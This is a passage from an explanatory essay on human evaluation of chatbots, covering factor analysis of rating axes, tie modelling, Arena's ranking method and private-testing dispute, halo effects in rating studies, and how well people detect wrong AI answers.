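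estimated correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't noise. In an invented example, the scores for effectiveness and reasoning each have a reliability of 0.95, and their observed correlation is 0.956. The estimate is then 0.956 ÷ 0.95, or 1.006. The two scores agree about as closely as two noisy measurements of a single quality would, and a little sampling error pushes the estimate past 1.

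Given such an estimate, the ratings don't justify treating effectiveness and reasoning as two axes, but the two could still be different qualities. Raters may have let one impression decide both scores, or each of the six chatbots may have been good at both or at neither. An impossible estimate can also arise when the assumed factors are wrong in some other way, for example if one question belongs under two factors.

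When the researchers let the data determine the factors, the versions with three and five factors also gave impossible results, explaining more than 100% of the variance in some ratings. The version with four was more stable, and they settled on these axes:

- *task performance*, which includes reasoning
- *communication style*, which includes tone, personality and the amount of detail
- *interaction fluidity*, or how smoothly the chatbot adapts to what the user says
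- *trust*, which includes ethics and safety

Within each group, people's answers to the questions were very consistent. The researchers measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is not the alpha used earlier for agreement between raters. It was 0.969 for the eight questions on task performance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.80 between any two. But high consistency within the groups doesn't show that the groups measure different things. If one general impression drove all 30 ratings, any eight of them would have a high Cronbach's alpha.

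The evidence for exactly four axes is therefore weak. Petrova and colleagues found that effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness form one closely related group, yet they gave adaptiveness a separate axis. They describe the choice of four as a compromise between what the data supported and how finely they wanted to distinguish the qualities.

None of the five questions in the main study was specifically about empathy. In the pilot, one question covered empathy, honesty and fairness together. A participant who felt understood in the main study could have recorded that under communication style or interaction fluidity, or only in the choice of overall winner. The researchers acknowledge that empathy, humour and creativity may influence preferences in some conversations.

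### One conversation with two chatbots at once

In the main study, participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous chatbots shown side by side. They had to take at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. The researchers removed anyone with three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample.

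Petrova and colleagues sent the same messages to both chatbots so that people would compare them in identical contexts. The contexts can still differ after the first reply. If one chatbot asks whether the user eats fish and the other offers a recipe, "yes, I do" makes sense only as an answer to the first. The 2022 comparison of five methods avoided this problem when workers chose between replies, because both chatbots continued from the reply the worker had picked.

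A program chose which chatbots each person compared, favouring pairs whose result was hard to predict. This made the votes more informative, but it also made raw win rates misleading, because strong chatbots were often paired with other strong ones. Petrova and colleagues therefore needed a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each opponent.

### A formula with a place for ties

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a skill and predicts results from the difference in skill. Davidson's extension adds ties. If η is chatbot A's skill minus chatbot B's, the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model gives these chances:

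- A wins: e^η ÷ Z
- tie: ν ÷ Z
- B wins: e^−η ÷ Z

Z is the sum e^η + ν + e^−η, which makes the three chances add up to 1. The *tie parameter* ν is higher on axes where people call more ties.

For two equal chatbots, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν ÷ (2 + ν). We can turn this around to get the tie parameter from a tie rate:

ν = 2 × tie rate ÷ (1 − tie rate)

A tie rate of 10% gives 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, and a tie rate of 65% gives 1.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 3.7. These are close to the rates that HUMAINE found for the overall winner and for trust. (The real pairs weren't equal, and an unequal pair produces fewer ties, so the fitted parameters must be somewhat higher.)

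Now suppose that A is better than B by η = 0.5 on both questions:

| | Tie parameter 0.22 | Tie parameter 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A better | 67% | 28% |
| Tie | 9% | 62% |
| B better | 24% | 10% |
| A's margin over B | 42 points | 17 points |

The same skill gap produces a much smaller margin of wins on the second question, but A gets 73% of the votes in both columns among people who name a winner. A small margin on trust can therefore mean that most people saw no difference, even if most of those who did see one preferred the same model.

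Frequent ties also make an axis harder to measure. For closely matched chatbots, the precision of the estimated gap depends on how many people name a winner. At a 65% tie rate, 35 people in 100 name one, compared with 90 in 100 at a 10% tie rate. An axis like trust therefore needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons to measure a gap with the same precision.

The formula simplifies by using the same tie parameter for all raters on each axis. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on the project up to June 2026, finds that some people are readier than others to name a winner, and that a rater's past votes help to predict whether she will call a tie next time.

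### Why people name a winner when an axis is tied

The tie votes varied widely between questions:

| Question | Share of tie votes |
|---|---|
| Trust | 65% |
| Task performance | 32% to 39%, depending on age |
| Interaction fluidity | between task performance and communication style |
| Communication style | 17% to 20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | 10% |

So people often picked an overall winner without picking one on trust. The conversations may have given them nothing to judge trust by. Participants mostly asked for information, on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and getting a decent recipe from each of two chatbots reveals little about their ethics. Petrova and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend testing trust with special scenarios, but they also suggest that the chatbots might have become about equally safe. We can't tell from the votes which explanation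 is right, because the questionnaire had a single answer for both "equally good" and "I couldn't tell".

That explanation fits task performance less well, because nearly everyone brought a task. Bhatia (2026), writing for Prolific in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reported that about four in ten votes on task performance were still ties in a later set of chatbots. She suggests that everyday requests are too easy to reveal differences between good chatbots, so people decide by how the conversation feels instead.

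Small advantages may also add up. Suppose a rater calls a tie whenever a difference feels smaller than 5 points on her own scale, and chatbot A seems better by 2 points on each of the four axes. She would call four ties and still prefer A by 8 points overall. Raters may also have based their overall choice on something the axes don't cover, such as speed, which they could compare because both replies appeared on screen as the chatbots wrote them.

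The order of the questions could matter too. The question about the overall winner came last, and after several ties a person may feel that she ought to choose a model. Researchers could test this by asking that question first in half the conversations.

Prolific sorted 48,864 votes that named an overall winner according to whether each axis agreed with it:

| Pattern | What the rater did | Share |
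|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Preferred the winner on the axes, with at most one tie | about 42% |
| Focus | Preferred the winner on some axes and called the rest tied | about 41% |
| Flip | Preferred the loser on at least one axis | about 17% |

The flips show that some raters can tell the axes apart, because in a flip the rater says the loser was better at something. Raters were also slightly less enthusiastic about the winner after a flip. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use the winner again, they averaged 4.52 after a sweep, 4.40 after a focus vote and 4.27 after a flip, although a leaderboard counts each of these as one win.

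Yet a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the answers to the five questions, which Prolific interprets as a halo effect. A halo effect is compatible with the tie rates, because a person with a strong overall preference may favor the same chatbot on every question where she noticed something and call the rest tied. But as in the 2020 study, one chatbot may actually have been better in several respects.

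I am less convinced by another use that Prolific makes of the 65%. Its researchers used the length, quality and other features of the replies to predict which chatbot people would choose, and were right at most about 66% of the time. They think the match between the two figures is probably not a coincidence. But the 65% is a share of variance, and the 66% is a rate of correct guesses, which would be 50% by chance. If preferences followed a bell curve, a predictor that explained 65% of their variance would be right about 80% of the time.

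### A 95.6% chance of being best

Petrova and colleagues ranked the chatbots on the main leaderboard by the points each would earn if it were compared once with each of the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The average score is therefore 13.5 and the maximum is 27. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by DeepSeek's V3 model.

The researchers used a Bayesian method, as the PersonaChat study did for its calibration. A program drew many sets of model skills that fit the votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest skill in 95.6% of the draws, so the researchers give it a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

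A high probability of being best doesn't mean a large lead. With enough votes, a chatbot that wins 51% of its comparisons against the runner-up could have a 99% probability of being best. Gemini's probability of 95.6% implies that it was ahead of DeepSeek in at least 95.6% of the draws. If the draws follow a bell curve, its lead is at least 1.7 standard errors. The two-sample test used earlier for the eight chatbots of 2020 requires 1.96, so Gemini's lead might not pass it.

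The probability also depends on which chatbots are compared. In an earlier release of Prolific's *HUMAINE*, with 27 chatbots and 21,352 comparisons, it was about 97%. If Prolific had added a chatbot rated close to Gemini, the probability could have fallen sharply without any change in Gemini's quality.

The ranking below the top two is less certain. Mistral's Magistral Medium and two versions of xAI's Grok had closely overlapping intervals, and many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically tied. The study had an average of only 63 comparisons for each of the 378 possible pairs, although the statistical model also uses indirect evidence. For example, if A often beats B and B often beats C, A is probably better than C.

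### Leading on one axis and trailing on another

Several chatbots' ranks varied widely across axes. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and interaction fluidity. Magistral Medium was second on interaction fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. Its low rank on trust is the least certain of these results, because many trust comparisons were ties, which left fewer votes to rank the chatbots by.

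The paper is inconsistent about which model came first. In their results, Petrova and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every axis, but in their discussion they write that DeepSeek V3 leads on communication style. The earlier release doesn't resolve this, since Prolific wrote there that Gemini led on nearly all the questions and that Grok 3 had a small edge on trust. The safest conclusion is that Gemini was at or near the top on every axis.

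By June 2026, the leaderboard had 51 chatbots. Prolific found that the highest-ranked ones were good on every axis but led none, while the chatbots that led an axis were weaker on the others. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came fourth overall and first on interaction fluidity. A chatbot that comes second on all four axes can easily rank above four specialists that each come first on one.

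In July, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra, Luna and Sol. More than 2,000 people tested them within a day, and Bhatia reports these ranks among 54 chatbots:

| Question | Terra | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 14 | 33 | 35 |
| Trust | 19 | 33 | 34 |
| Interaction fluidity | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Communication style | 29 | 35 | 38 |
| Overall winner | 27 | 36 | 38 |

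Terra's overall rank is close to its rank on communication style, its weakest axis, and far below its rank on task performance. Luna's overall rank is lower than its rank on any single axis. This can happen when several rivals are each much better than Luna on one axis and only slightly worse on the others, and so rank above it overall. But the ranks are imprecise, and a difference of three places may not be real. Each new chatbot had about 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considers enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank.

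Direct comparisons between Terra and Sol are better evidence that raters distinguish the axes. In 199 conversations, raters who expressed a preference chose Terra 74% of the time on task performance but only 61% on communication style. If ties were as common as elsewhere in the project (about 40% of votes on task performance and 18% on communication style), each percentage has a standard error of about four points. The 13-point gap is then unlikely to be chance, although Bhatia presumably picked this example because it was striking.

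### Age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova and colleagues recruited people in 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. Their statistical model adjusts its estimate of each chatbot's skill for every group. It keeps an adjustment close to zero unless the votes support a larger one, so that a few unusual votes in a small group don't look like a real preference. The researchers then weighted each group by its share of the population in census data.

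Rankings varied most by age. On average, a chatbot's rank in an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

The chatbots' ranks would shift somewhat between groups by chance, even if all the groups had the same tastes. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 for each chatbot. A win rate from 160 votes has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is enough to swap the ranks of closely matched chatbots. The shifts for politics and ethnicity could therefore be mostly noise. The age groups were about as large as the others, so sample size doesn't explain why ranks shifted twice as much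 by age.

Older people also declared ties more often. The tie rate for the overall winner rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest, and for task performance it rose from 32% to 39%. The age groups differed little on communication style. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger users have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should do. But participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked questions that both chatbots answered equally well.

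The statistical model adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so it can't represent a preference found only among, say, young Republicans. The researchers tested this simplification on tie rates and found that such combinations explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between subgroups. The largest effect, 8.5 percentage points, was for politics combined with ethnicity in the UK. Some of the UK subgroups were tiny, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with 26 observations. At a tie rate of 10%, 26 votes give a standard error of about six percentage points.

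Prolific's later report puts the effect of demographics on how people judge, such as whether they make sweeps or flips, at only about 1%. This seems to reverse the earlier emphasis on demographics, but the figure does not measure their effect on which chatbot wins. People of different ages and ethnicities also used the five questions in nearly the same way. But rankings did differ by country. DeepSeek's chatbots and Qwen's leading one rank three or four places higher in the US, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models do better in the UK.

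A difference between groups can change a ranking even if it barely helps predict individual votes. Suppose 53% of Americans and 47% of Britons prefer model A to model B. With equal numbers from each country, nationality explains only 0.36% of the variance in votes (the square of the six-point gap, 0.06²), but A still wins in the US and loses in the UK.

### How Arena turns intervals into ranks

The best-known leaderboard based on human votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It began in 2023 as a free website where visitors write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Petrova and colleagues object that its visitors are self-selected, often vote after very little conversation, and give only one verdict. To fix these problems, HUMAINE recruits its participants, requires at least three turns of conversation, and collects verdicts on separate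 axes.

Arena first used Elo ratings, as chess does. These change after every game, so they depend on the order of the results. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a move to the Bradley-Terry model, which is fitted to all the votes together. This suits chatbots better as long as they stay the same, and gives steadier scores and confidence intervals.

In November 2025, Arena changed how it presents ranks. Each chatbot now has a *raw rank*, which is its position by score, and a *rank spread*, the range of positions that the confidence intervals allow. The best possible rank is one plus the number of chatbots whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other chatbots whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. An invented example with three chatbots shows how this works:

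| Chatbot | Score and interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 (1495 to 1505) | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1492 (1487 to 1497) | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1484 (1479 to 1489) | 3 | 2 to 3 |

B's interval overlaps both of the others, so B could rank anywhere from first to third. A's interval is entirely above C's, so C can't be first and A can't be third.

Arena defines two chatbots as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C are therefore tied, because both spreads include second place, even though their score intervals don't overlap. This definition separates chatbots even less often than the rule that intervals must not overlap, which separates two equal chatbots only about 0.6% of the time. Such caution is useful on a leaderboard with hundreds of possible comparisons, but for one particular pair, the gap between the two scores is more useful.

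Adding 100 to every Bradley-Terry score changes none of the predicted wins, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The width of a single chatbot's interval depends partly on which reference point the analysts hold fixed. To test whether two chatbots differ, we need the standard error of the difference between their scores, which their separate intervals don't provide.

### The dispute over private testing

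*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) is the main critique of Arena. According to Prolific's summary of the paper, a few companies benefited from undisclosed private tests, better access to data and uneven removal of old chatbots. Prolific has a stake in this dispute because it sells access to the kind of recruited sample that Arena lacks. Arena also has a stake, since LMArena began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025.

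The objection to private testing is that a company can try several versions and publish only the luckiest. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, an Arena score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tested ten equally good versions this way, the highest score would be about 17 points too high on average. A 400-point lead on Arena's scale means about ten wins for every loss, so a 17-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 52.4% instead of 50%. This difference is small but could still move a chatbot several places where scores are close together.

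Arena replies that its critics greatly overstate the effect, and that any real boost in score must come from a better chatbot. This is partly right, because picking the best version selects a better product if the versions differ in quality. The advantage from luck also shrinks as new votes arrive after release. Adding 9,000 votes to the original 1,000 reduces an inflation of 17 points to less than 2.

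It therefore matters whether new votes arrive before people read the score. Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released chatbot. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions privately. Each test normally continues until the version has at least 1,000 votes, unless the company withdraws it.

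Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of a chatbot and got different scores. Arena replies that the scores were within a reasonable confidence interval, and that the critics left out the intervals Arena had shared. Chance alone would make two identical chatbots with 1,000 votes each differ by more than about 30 points in one case out of 20.

More votes can't fix the complaint about data. Under its current policy, Arena shares conversations with companies that test unreleased chatbots, to help them improve those chatbots. A company that tests often can therefore learn more about the prompts Arena's visitors write. Its chatbot might then get better at answering those prompts, and win votes fairly, without improving as much on others. Arena releases part of its data publicly, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it.

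The argument about removing chatbots concerns the Bradley-Terry model itself. Scores from different periods are comparable only if enough chatbots link them and people keep asking similar questions. If visitors begin to ask harder questions after a chatbot is removed, its score reflects an easier test. Arena keeps a public list of retired chatbots and reserves the right to retire more, for example when a newer version exists. It also reweights the votes so that chatbots it shows more often don't distort the scores, but this doesn't make up for missing votes.

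Arena has found biases in its own votes. In an experiment that began in March 2026, it took 10% of ordinary chats and, halfway through, turned them into comparisons between two chatbots. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that people favoured the chatbot on the left, and that a chatbot had an advantage if the same company had made the one used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model before it began counting these votes in May. It leaves out conversations in which the user skipped the vote, some of which HUMAINE would have recorded as ties, so everyone it counts has named a winner.

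## How closely separate ratings move together: two studies of 2026

In HUMAINE, a single factor explained most of the variation in people's votes, but about one voter in six preferred the losing chatbot on at least one axis. Votes record which chatbot was better but not by how much, so rating scales are more useful for measuring how closely the axes move together. Two studies from 2026 used rating scales, one with people who read conversations about films and the other with people who talked to voice assistants. Both found strong correlations, which could come from a halo effect or from other causes.

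### Eighteen axes for conversations about films

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* tested a questionnaire designed for chatbots that recommend things. In place of chatbot conversations, the researchers used 200 conversations in which one person suggested films to another. They had 124 crowdworkers imagine being the person looking for a film and rate conversations from 1 to 5 on 18 axes. Every worker also got one conversation known to be of low quality. After the researchers removed seven workers who failed this or other checks, each conversation had about five ratings on every axis.

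The table shows the reliability of some of these ratings (the share of their variance that isn't noise):

| Axis | One rating | Average of about five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

If one rating has reliability s, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

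s ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

By this formula, humanness would need about 16 raters per conversation to match the 0.69 that accuracy reached with five.

Without a correction for strict and lenient raters, 17 of the 18 axes had an estimated reliability of zero. These zeros are more likely a fitting error than a sign that uncorrected ratings contain no information. If conversations are assigned to raters at random, the correction should hardly change the reliability of a single rating, and for transparency, the remaining axis, reliability was 0.22 with or without it. Alpha, which doesn't correct for strictness either, was between 0.14 and 0.28.

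Agreement also depends on how much the conversations differ. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) collected ratings of 467 conversations with nine real recommender chatbots, some of which were much better than others. Alpha for how well the chatbot understood the user was 0.50, twice the 0.25 in the film study.

Thirteen of the 18 film axes fell into three closely related groups:

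- satisfaction, trust, and the intention to use the recommender and to buy what it suggests
- the user's control, and the recommender's adaptability and attentiveness
- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

The researchers conclude that these groups merge into one general signal of quality, which they call a halo effect. The other five axes (humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and interaction adequacy) remained separate from this signal and from each other.

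Some of this separation may only be noise. By the correction formula from HUMAINE's pilot, the correlation between two scores with unrelated noise can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This limit is 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction, and √(0.41 × 0.69), or about 0.53, for humanness and satisfaction. Humanness would therefore look more independent than accuracy even if raters were really rating satisfaction in both cases. But noise can't explain all of the separation, because novelty stayed separate with a reliability of 0.59, while user control and response quality had the same reliability and merged with other axes.

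Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), in *FineD-Eval*, found a similar pattern in ratings of real chatbot conversations, each rated by five judges. Correlations between the 11 axes ran from 0.38 to 0.88. Coherence and understanding were close to interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.83. Consistency was less closely related to the other axes, and judges agreed on it least. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found weaker correlations in ratings of several kinds of computer-written text, below 0.5 for most pairs of axes. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a conversation was, two qualities that overlap in meaning.

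### Seven voice assistants, one conversation each

In the second study, *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each talk for about ten minutes with one of seven AI models through a voice interface. The model and scenario were assigned at random. A fifth of participants chatted freely, two fifths had a goal such as planning a week's meals, and two fifths had a task such as booking a flight in a simulated system. Afterwards, all participants rated the assistant from 1 to 6 on four axes and on overall satisfaction.

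The table shows how each axis correlates with overall satisfaction. The middle column is an estimate from the study's published averages and standard errors.

| Axis | Across all 776 conversations | Among people who used the same model | Across the averages of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of speech | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Naturalness | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Response quality | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
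| Task effectiveness | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Gan and colleagues conclude from the first column that people care more about good answers and finished tasks than about natural conversation. Yet among the 621 people who expressed some dissatisfaction, the most common complaint was a robotic or unnatural way of speaking (43%, compared with 24% for failed tasks).

Both findings can be true. A robotic voice, like the mistakes in the Emory study, can predict satisfaction only if it varies between conversations, and nearly every assistant may have sounded a little robotic. This fits the average scores, which were lower for naturalness than for overall satisfaction in all seven models.

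### Why averages correlate more strongly

A person's rating depends on the model and on other things, such as the task, the person's standards and luck. In this study, the variance in overall satisfaction was about 0.3 between models and 1.9 among people who used the same model, so the choice of model explained only about 13% of the variance in single ratings.

Averaging the ratings of about 111 people per model cuts the variance from sources other than the model by a factor of about 111, from 1.9 to about 0.02. The averages therefore vary almost entirely because the models differ. Better models tended to score higher on every axis, so the averages on different axes are very strongly correlated.

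Gan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to averaging and to having only seven models. Averaging does explain them, but having so few models makes a correlation unreliable and can lower it as easily as raise it.

Averaging can also lower a correlation. Suppose generous people give every chatbot high scores both for knowledge and for how much it talked about itself, but the more knowledgeable chatbots don't talk about themselves more than the others. The two ratings will correlate across conversations because some raters are more generous than others. The average ratings will hardly correlate across chatbots, because generosity cancels out when every chatbot meets a similar mix of people. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) therefore uses separate terms in its statistical model for the correlation within one system and the correlation across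 systems.

A developer needs the correlation across chatbots to find out whether those with more natural speech are also more popular, but the correlation among users of a single chatbot to find out what separates its good conversations from its bad ones.

### The uncertainty of a correlation over seven chatbots

An ordinary confidence interval works poorly for a correlation near 1. The correlation can't go above 1, so sampling noise has more room to lower it than to raise it. The usual solution is *Fisher's transformation*, which stretches the scale near its ends:

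z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

Here r is the correlation and ln is the natural logarithm. The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of chatbots. For the correlation of 0.95 between understanding and satisfaction across seven models,

z = ½ × ln(1.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.83

standard error = 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5

The interval for z is 1.83 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.85 to 2.81. Reversing the transformation turns these limits into correlations of 0.69 and 0.99. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

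| What correlates with overall quality or satisfaction | Based on | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, voice assistants | 7 models | 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| Effectiveness, voice assistants | 776 conversations | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Naturalness, voice assistants | 776 conversations | 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| Empathy, 2020 study | 8 chatbots | 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Knowledge, 2020 study | 8 chatbots | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
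| Personal, 2020 study | 8 chatbots | 0.42 | −0.40 to 0.87 |

Across conversations, naturalness clearly correlates less strongly with satisfaction than effectiveness does. Across the seven models, naturalness has the second-highest correlation with satisfaction of the four axes, but the four correlations are too close and too uncertain for their order to be meaningful.

For the Personal axis in the 2020 study, the interval runs from a moderate negative correlation to a very strong positive one. It overlaps slightly with the interval for empathy, but in a test that accounts for both correlations using the same overall scores, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the true correlations were the same.

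Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow for the 2020 study. Fisher's method assumes that the chatbots are independent, but Smith and colleagues built several of the eight from others in the group.

### Three explanations for a high correlation

The halo effect is an old problem in ratings of people. *Procedures in employment psychology* quotes figures that the psychologist Edward Thorndike collected from one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character. Intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but intelligence is unlikely to be so closely related to physique, so the judge's general opinion of each cadet probably affected all the scores.

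An axis could also cause the overall judgement, as empathy may have done in the 2020 study, but this can't be the only explanation for the voice assistants. If the four axes were uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with satisfaction could add up to at most 1, because together the axes can't explain more than all of the variance in satisfaction. Across the 776 conversations, the squares add up to about 2, so the axes must be correlated with each other. The correlations between them ranged from 0.52 to 0.79.

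The remaining explanation is that some chatbots really are good at everything. Something similar seems to be true of people at work. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and still found a general factor after controlling for halo error and three other kinds of measurement error.

Differences between models can account for the high correlations across the seven averages, but not for the correlations of 0.59 to 0.76 among people who used the same model. But a single conversation can also go well or badly in every respect. For example, if the assistant mishears the date of a flight, its understanding, answers and effectiveness all suffer. Because each person rated only one conversation, someone who gives high scores to everything looks the same as someone who had an excellent conversation.

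For the task scenarios, Gan and colleagues had a record of how many steps each assistant completed. Across the seven models, this progress correlated at 0.87 with satisfaction and 0.85 with rated effectiveness, so the ratings have a basis in what the assistants did. But if people had judged effectiveness separately from their general impression, we would expect effectiveness ratings to follow progress more closely than satisfaction ratings do. Seven models are too few to settle this, since the interval for 0.87 runs from 0.34 to 0.98. People could also see their progress on the screen, and finishing a task could earn them a $1 bonus in a study that paid $4 at most, which may have made them more generous on every question.

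### Designs that separate the explanations

Correlations alone can't settle which explanation is right, but changing how researchers collect the ratings can help:

| Design | If there is a halo effect | If the axis causes the overall judgement | If the chatbots are good at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people rate each axis | The correlation falls | The correlation mostly remains | The correlation mostly remains |
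| Shuffled questions | Scores may depend on which question came first | The order makes little difference | The order makes little difference |
| Chatbots altered on one axis only | Scores on unrelated axes change too | Overall quality changes, but unrelated axes don't | Only the altered axis changes |

Using different raters for each score, as the Emory study did, stops one person's general impression from affecting both scores. The correlation will also fall somewhat because different people's random rating errors are unrelated, so researchers need to know each score's reliability before attributing the whole drop to removing the halo effect. If participants chat with the bots themselves, each could answer just one question. Researchers could then calculate correlations across chatbots but not across conversations, because no conversation would have two scores.

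Sometimes it also helps to hide information from raters. In a contest for programs that turn a set of facts into sentences, crowdworkers judged the quality of a text with the facts beside it and its naturalness without them, so they couldn't mark down its naturalness for getting a fact wrong. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), collecting the ratings separately minimises the correlation between them. The method came from *RankME* (2018), which argues that separate criteria are important for identifying what a program does wrong. For chatbots, researchers could remove the facts from a transcript before asking about empathy, though a reply may make little sense without them.

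Shuffling the questions tests whether answering one influences the next. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) kept the order fixed in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, in which 38 people rated lines from a negotiation exercise, half written by professionals and half by a language model. Across 874 ratings, overall quality correlated at 0.66 with how interesting a line was, 0.57 with how well it fitted the context and 0.50 with how natural it was.

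But the question about overall quality came last and began "Given your answers above", which told people to base their overall score on the scores they had just given, so some correlation was built in. The 874 ratings are also far from independent, since they came from only 38 people and covered only 46 lines.

Even so, any halo effect was too weak to merge all the axes. People rated the language model's lines higher for using the background information in the exercise, at least early in the conversation, but not for overall quality. When they had to choose between the two lines, most preferred the professionals' line in 20 of the 23 turns.

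Shuffling the questions can't remove an impression people formed before seeing them. For that, researchers have to change one quality of a chatbot and leave the rest alone. See and colleagues did this in the PersonaChat study by limiting repetition, which raised the scores on all eight axes. *CompanionSim* (2026) prompted some chatbots to behave like companions. American participants found these chatbots slightly less likable and had less cognitive trust in them, meaning trust in their competence and reliability. Women and older participants also found them less humanlike, while none of the ratings from men or younger participants changed significantly.

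One change in behaviour thus affected several ratings, as we would expect from a halo effect. But people may also have had a good reason to trust these chatbots less, such as suspecting that the friendliness was meant to influence them. A better test would include a rating that the change shouldn't affect. For example, researchers could correct a chatbot's factual errors, keep its sympathetic remarks word for word, and ask people to rate its empathy. If the empathy score rose, the most likely cause would be people's general impression of the chatbot.

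Testing a score's *discriminant validity* means checking that it doesn't vary with things it shouldn't measure. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), researchers interviewed people who collect human labels and ratings, and none reported doing such checks. The paper describes one check that needs no new ratings, in which researchers train a model on the existing ones and see whether it can predict something they shouldn't contain. If a model could predict from the empathy scores alone which chatbots had got their facts right, the scores would probably be measuring more than empathy.

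## Whether raters' scores for knowledge and empathy track correct answers

The knowledge ratings in the 2020 study recorded people's impressions, which a halo effect can distort. People who don't know the answer to a question also can't tell that a chatbot got it wrong. Researchers can measure how well these impressions track accuracy by asking people to rate answers whose accuracy is already known.

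### Rating right and wrong answers

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 5,151 American adults who regularly use AI each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about the drug, for example, recommended starting on 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Everyone then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

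Correct answers received an average rating of 3.78, and wrong ones 3.63. The difference is real but very small, with a confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.20. If the ratings follow a bell curve, with their standard deviation of about 0.92, a random person who saw a correct answer would rate it higher than a random person who saw a wrong one would rate theirs only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody could tell the difference.

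The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, which anyone who remembered the formula could have caught. Yet among the roughly 4,100 people who also saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence, the gap in scores between right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly between topics.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Among the same 4,100 people, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on a 5-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. So people cared a lot about accuracy but had mostly failed to tell whether the answer was right. The experiment used only one wrong answer per topic, and people may check answers to their own questions more carefully.

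An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), similarly found that participants considered inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

### An assistant that is always wrong

People might judge a chatbot's accuracy better after several conversations with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five hard questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told the model which one to argue for. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. The 123 students in one experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in another didn't.

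Afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life and how often it had said something wrong:

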